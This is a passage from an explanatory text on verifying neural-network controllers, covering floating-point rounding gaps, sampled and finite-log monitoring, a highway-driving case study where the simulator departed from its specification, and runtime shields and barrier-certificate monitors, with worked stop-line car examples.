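2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ = 0,

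while double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of the operations matters too, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 in both formats.

Suppose the stop-line car's network computes braking's lead over coasting with the first sum. A verifier correctly proves that the lead is 1, but in the car the two scores tie. If the software resolves ties in favour of coasting, the car coasts. These numbers are extreme, but a network adds up many smaller products, and each addition can lose a little precision.

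Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, were the first to exploit this gap systematically. They tested image classifiers with a verifier meant to find every violation in a region. In 82 of 320 attempts, they found an image that the running software misclassified within a region the verifier had certified as safe. They chose cases that the network only just passed, so the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

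Jia and Rinard warn that a margin guarantees nothing without a known limit on the rounding error, because the error can be much larger in some networks than in others. Requiring braking to lead by at least 0.1 is therefore not enough on its own. A small margin was enough for the Java controller's centimetre readings because their rounding error had a known limit.

Some verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, so their answers are correct for the network computed in exact arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved that these answers can still be wrong about the deployed network, and none of the verifiers they tested was reliable for it. Its output depends on the precision and order of the additions, which can change with the processor, the software library or the number of inputs processed together. They also showed that someone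 could deliberately build a network that behaves well in one computing environment and badly in another, so the difference in output is not always small.

The certified checker in Imandra uses exact arithmetic, so its result may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds. Vehicle's stored hash can't detect that the car has a new processor, which may round differently, because the network file stays the same. A certificate should therefore name the hardware, the precision and the order of operations it assumes. If the car always adds in one known order, a verifier can follow the same order and round its bounds outwards, so that they hold for the deployed network. Developers can also restrict the network's weights and intermediate values to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error completely.

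An easy test is to run the inputs with the narrowest proven margins on the car's own computer, using different batch sizes. If any action changes, the problem is present, but the test can miss it.

### Verifying the code itself

Engineers can also verify the program that will run. In *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues did this for a cooling tower of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. A preliminary network with four hidden layers of eight neurons selects the tower's operating mode and fan speed. It runs on a programmable logic controller, an industrial computer. The researchers checked the controller code with PLCverif and the network with nnenum.

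Using nnenum required copying the weights by hand, dropping the network's final softmax functions, which turn scores into positive shares, and splitting the network in two because nnenum accepts only one output. As a result, nnenum could not check the requirement that the fan run at 60% to 100% of full speed in ventilation mode, which involves both outputs. It also could not check whether the softmax calculation overflows. In exact arithmetic, softmax values are always positive, so a negative value in the code means that a number has grown too large for the machine.

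PLCverif could express both properties, but it covered less in other ways. The temperatures had one decimal place, so an input from 20 to 25 degrees could take only 51 values, and the check covered only two consecutive controller cycles. One formula was also narrower than its English description, in which a tower in ventilation mode stays in that mode if all the temperatures rise. The formula requires ventilation mode whenever the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 degrees, so it covers rises from only one starting point.

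### What happens between two readings

Suppose a fast robot arm must stay at least 2 m from a post. At time t, in seconds, its distance in metres is

d(t) = 2.5 + cos(2πt).

A monitor that reads the distance at every whole second always records 3.5 m. Halfway between readings, the distance falls to 1.5 m, and the arm is too close for a third of every second. The log therefore satisfies G(d ≥ 2) even though the actual movement violates it.

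Two readings per second would reveal the violation, but a faster arm could deceive a faster monitor in the same way. A reliable check needs a limit on how fast the distance can change. If it changes by at most u metres per second, and two readings d₁ and d₂ are h seconds apart, the distance between them never falls below

(d₁ + d₂)/2 − uh/2.

This arm moves at up to 6.3 m/s. With one reading per second, the formula guarantees a distance of only 0.35 m, so the log cannot support the claim. With four readings per second, the lowest pair is 2.5 m and 1.5 m. These readings show the violation directly, and the formula guarantees that the arm never comes closer than about 1.2 m.

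The dL proof for the stop-line car covers every moment of the drive, while the car's log contains only separate readings. Any crossing will still show in the log because the car cannot reverse. When one car follows another, the log may not show that the gap was briefly too small, because the gap can shrink and grow again between readings.

### Logs that end

LTL usually describes infinite runs, but every log is finite, so some formulas change meaning when they are checked against a log. On an infinite run, GF p means that p holds infinitely often, while FG p means that p always holds from some point on. A shuttle that returns to the depot every ten steps and drives around in between satisfies GF depot but not FG depot.

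On a finite run, GFp and FGp are equivalent because each is true exactly when p holds in the last state. GFp requires that from every state, p holds immediately or later. The last state has no later states, so p must hold there, and if it does, every earlier state also has a p ahead of it. FGp requires p to hold from some state through the end of the run, so p must hold in the last state. If it does, FGp is true because p holds from that state to the end.

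If the shuttle is at the depot at steps 10, 20, 30 and so on, a log that stops at step 100 satisfies both formulas, but one that stops at step 105 violates both. The verdict depends on when the recording stopped, so a monitor that applies the proved formula directly to the log checks a different property from the one in the proof.

The operator X, which means "in the next state", causes a similar problem at the end of a log. The improved translation of *cross* was (x ≤ s) ∧ X(x > s). Some definitions make every X formula true in the last state, so a car parked before the line would count as crossing when the log ends. Others make every X formula false there, so the check would miss a crossing just after the last entry.

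We can find such errors by cutting the last few entries off a log one at a time. If the monitor's verdict on GF depot keeps changing, the verdict reflects only the last entry. A better monitor has a third verdict, "undecided", and gives a definite one only if no continuation of the log could change it. This monitor can report a violation of G(cross → waved) as soon as it occurs, but it can never give a definite verdict on GF depot. Replacing that formula with "visit the depot at least every 20 steps" lets the monitor detect violations.

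### A highway proof for trips of any length

The physics can also differ from the model. The ABZ 2025 conference case study provided a written specification of highway driving and a simulator, highway-env, for training neural controllers. Prebet and colleagues proved a controller safe according to the specification, then compared it with networks trained in the simulator.

Their dL model has two cars in a single lane. The controlled car makes a decision at least once every T seconds, at irregular intervals if necessary. The other car can change its acceleration at any time, within the limits of its engine and brakes. The controlled car's brakes may also vary in strength, but they always deliver at least b. If B is the strongest braking of the car in front and L is the length of a car, the controlled car starts safely behind if

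x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + L < x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

where x₁ and v₁ belong to the controlled car and x₂ and v₂ to the one in front. The cars must not already overlap, and there must still be room if both brake until they stop. For example, take two cars at 20 m/s, with b = 4 m/s², B = 5 m/s² and L = 5 m. The car behind may need 50 m to stop and the one in front only 40 m, so their positions must be more than 15 m apart.

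The controller may choose any acceleration that leaves enough room to brake after its next decision. If its choice doesn't, it must brake. When the controlled car is in front, the danger comes from behind, so the car must accelerate rather than brake. Prebet and colleagues treat this case by imagining an observer who moves at the speed limit. To this observer, both cars seem to travel backwards, and accelerating to the speed limit looks like braking to a stop, so nearly the same argument applies.

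KeYmaera X checked the proof that the cars never collide, however long the trip lasts. Prebet and colleagues then extended the model to a network with separate scores for braking, holding speed and accelerating. They proved that the extended model allows only movements that the original allows, and used VerSAILLE to derive the condition that the network must meet.

### Where the simulator departed from the specification

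The first discrepancy concerned the actions. In the specification, "brake" slows the car unless it has already stopped. In the simulator's default configuration, it lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and other software then adjusts the car's speed towards the target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s, and the car accelerates. A proof about the specified action therefore does not apply to the simulator's default action. Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting that controls acceleration directly and trained a new network.

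Prebet and colleagues report that the new network, with two layers of 256 ReLUs, had no crashes in 1,000 default simulations. But in 3.6 hours the verifier listed 14,917 regions in which the network violated its condition. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have prevented. The number of crashes rose to 3,593 when the car in front made an emergency stop.

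The ordinary simulations missed these crashes because the other cars follow a model developed to study traffic congestion and rarely brake hard. The simulator also always gives the controlled car full braking power, whereas the specification allows weaker brakes. The simulator seems to start from only a small part of the permitted states, too. In 1,000 further simulations with a braking car in front and the weakest permitted brakes, the car controlled by the network crashed 99.6% of the time.

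Prebet and colleagues tried to fix the training. They started 80% of the runs in states from which the car could stay safe, and gave the other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop at each decision. They also made the network smaller, with two layers of 16 ReLUs, and fixed the braking strength at 5 m/s². The second network had no crashes in 1,000 simulations with emergency stops. Yet the verifier found 11,059 faulty regions, which led to 4,852 crashes in the default simulation and 8,713 with a braking car in front. The second network's verification covered up to five cars instead of two, so these figures do not show that it was worse than the first.

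In 181 of the default cases and 40 of the braking cases, the car still crashed when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator moves the cars in short time steps, and the result depends on the length of a step. The stop-line car, which needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, shows the same effect. If a simulator moves it at the speed it had at the start of each step, it needs 10.5 m with ten steps per second and 10.05 m with a hundred. A car that starts braking exactly 10 m from the line therefore crosses it in both simulations, though by much less with the shorter steps.

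Rerunning crashes with shorter time steps separates those caused by the network from those that happen under full braking. In the highway study, the full-braking crashes disappeared, but almost all of the crashes caused by the network remained.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current version of highway-env is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They had a written specification to justify siding with the model over the simulator, but they acknowledge that in other projects the model may be wrong. Neither the model nor the simulator provides evidence about how real brakes or drivers behave.

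### Monitors derived from a proof

Someone who has to deploy an imperfect network can check its decisions as it makes them. The formula that ModelPlex derives for VerSAILLE can also serve as the monitor. The safety proof covers every decision that satisfies the formula, even if nobody can inspect the controller's internals.

When a decision fails the check, VeriPhy replaces it with the action of a simple fallback controller, such as full braking. Justified Speculative Control, a form of shielding, instead selects the action the network ranks highest among those that pass, and it can also be used during training. VeriPhy can also generate the monitor's code with proofs about its machine arithmetic, which account for rounding in the monitor.

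Suppose the stop-line car is 16 m from the line, travelling at 10 m/s, and its network ranks accelerating first, coasting second and braking last. Accelerating for half a second would require 17.35 m, and coasting would require 15 m. If the monitor uses the chosen acceleration, as in the highway study, it rejects accelerating and accepts coasting. VeriPhy would then brake, while the shield would coast.

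Prebet and colleagues tested both methods on the first highway network. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations that ended in a crash, with the average reward in brackets.

| Car in front | Network alone | VeriPhy | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default behaviour | 0% (17.63) | 0% (16.72) | 0% (17.63) |
| Emergency braking | 99.6% (5.44) | 0% (16.47) | 0% (16.47) |

The shield prevented the crashes without lowering the reward in ordinary traffic, whereas VeriPhy's unnecessary braking lowered it slightly. These good results come from tests and are not proved, because the safety proof concerns the dL model, which the simulator does not follow exactly. The VeriPhy version was also a Python program without the usual guarantees about its code.

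### When the physics differs from the model

A monitor that checks only decisions cannot tell whether the car carries them out as expected. Suppose the stop-line car's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 m/s and 17.35 m from the line, the monitor allows the car to accelerate. Half a second later, the car is travelling at 11 m/s with 12.1 m left, and the monitor requires full braking. The network commands full braking, so every decision has satisfied the monitor. But with the weak brakes the car needs about 15.1 m to stop, which takes it 3 m past the line.

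ModelPlex can also produce a model monitor, which checks whether the latest movement is consistent with the physics model. After half a second of braking from 11 m/s, the car should be down to 8.5 m/s, but it is still at 9 m/s, so the model monitor raises an alarm. The alarm is correct but too late, because the car now needs 10.1 m to stop and has only 7.1 m left, and the only fallback is the same weak brakes.

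In the highway study, a full model monitor was impractical. The simulator departed from the dL model so often that the shield, which is meant to act only when the model fits, would have been inactive in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether each state satisfied the proof's invariant. They also had to loosen the speed limits in that check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

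Allowing for weak brakes in the proof from the start, as the highway model does with b, is safer. If the stop-line proof assumed only 4 m/s², the braking rule at 10 m/s would apply below about 20.4 m instead of 17.35 m, and the car in the example would have stopped in time. The choice of 4 m/s² then needs evidence from brake tests on wet roads and with worn parts.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

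Some controllers come with a certificate, such as a barrier function, instead of a dL proof. A barrier function assigns each state a number, which must be at least zero in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. While the number is at least zero, it can fall only at a limited rate, and that limit shrinks to zero as the number approaches zero. A system that starts with a value of at least zero therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

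For the stop-line car, one candidate is the distance between its stopping point and the line,

s − x − v²/(2B).

This quantity stays constant under full braking. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² while travelling at 10 m/s, the quantity falls at 14 m/s, which is acceptable only while there is enough room left.

For complicated systems, developers often train a neural network as the barrier function and then have to verify that it meets these conditions everywhere. The work can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. A check that needs 100 points for each of six variables has to cover a grid of 10¹² points, while the system follows a single path through them.

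*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) therefore verifies the certificate only for states the system could soon reach. At each reading, a monitor calculates a region that contains all of these states, and a verifier checks the barrier conditions throughout it. If the conditions fail anywhere, the monitor raises a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe such as an emergency stop. The region includes the states between readings, so the check also covers movements like the robot arm's.

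The monitor has to check far enough ahead for the fail-safe to work. If readings are ε seconds apart and the fail-safe needs h seconds, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε seconds. The 2ε is needed because one interval passes while the verifier runs and another passes before the next result is ready. The stop-line car takes a reading every 0.5 s and needs 2 s to stop from 10 m/s, so each check would have to cover 3 s and finish in less than 0.5 s.

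Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the monitor's check passes, the certificate holds along the system's path for the next h seconds. They tested the method on a satellite rendezvous and report that it added little computation. The guarantee covers only those h seconds, so a controller that has passed every check so far may still trigger the fail-safe later. The monitor can also give false alarms, because the region it checks contains states that the system will never reach.

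The method works without access to the controller, but the region it uses must contain the system's next states. If engineers calculate the region for brakes that slow the car at 5 m/s², a car with weaker brakes can leave it, and the verifier will have checked the wrong states. Each new reading corrects the starting point of the next region but not the assumption about the brakes, which must come from measurements on real cars.
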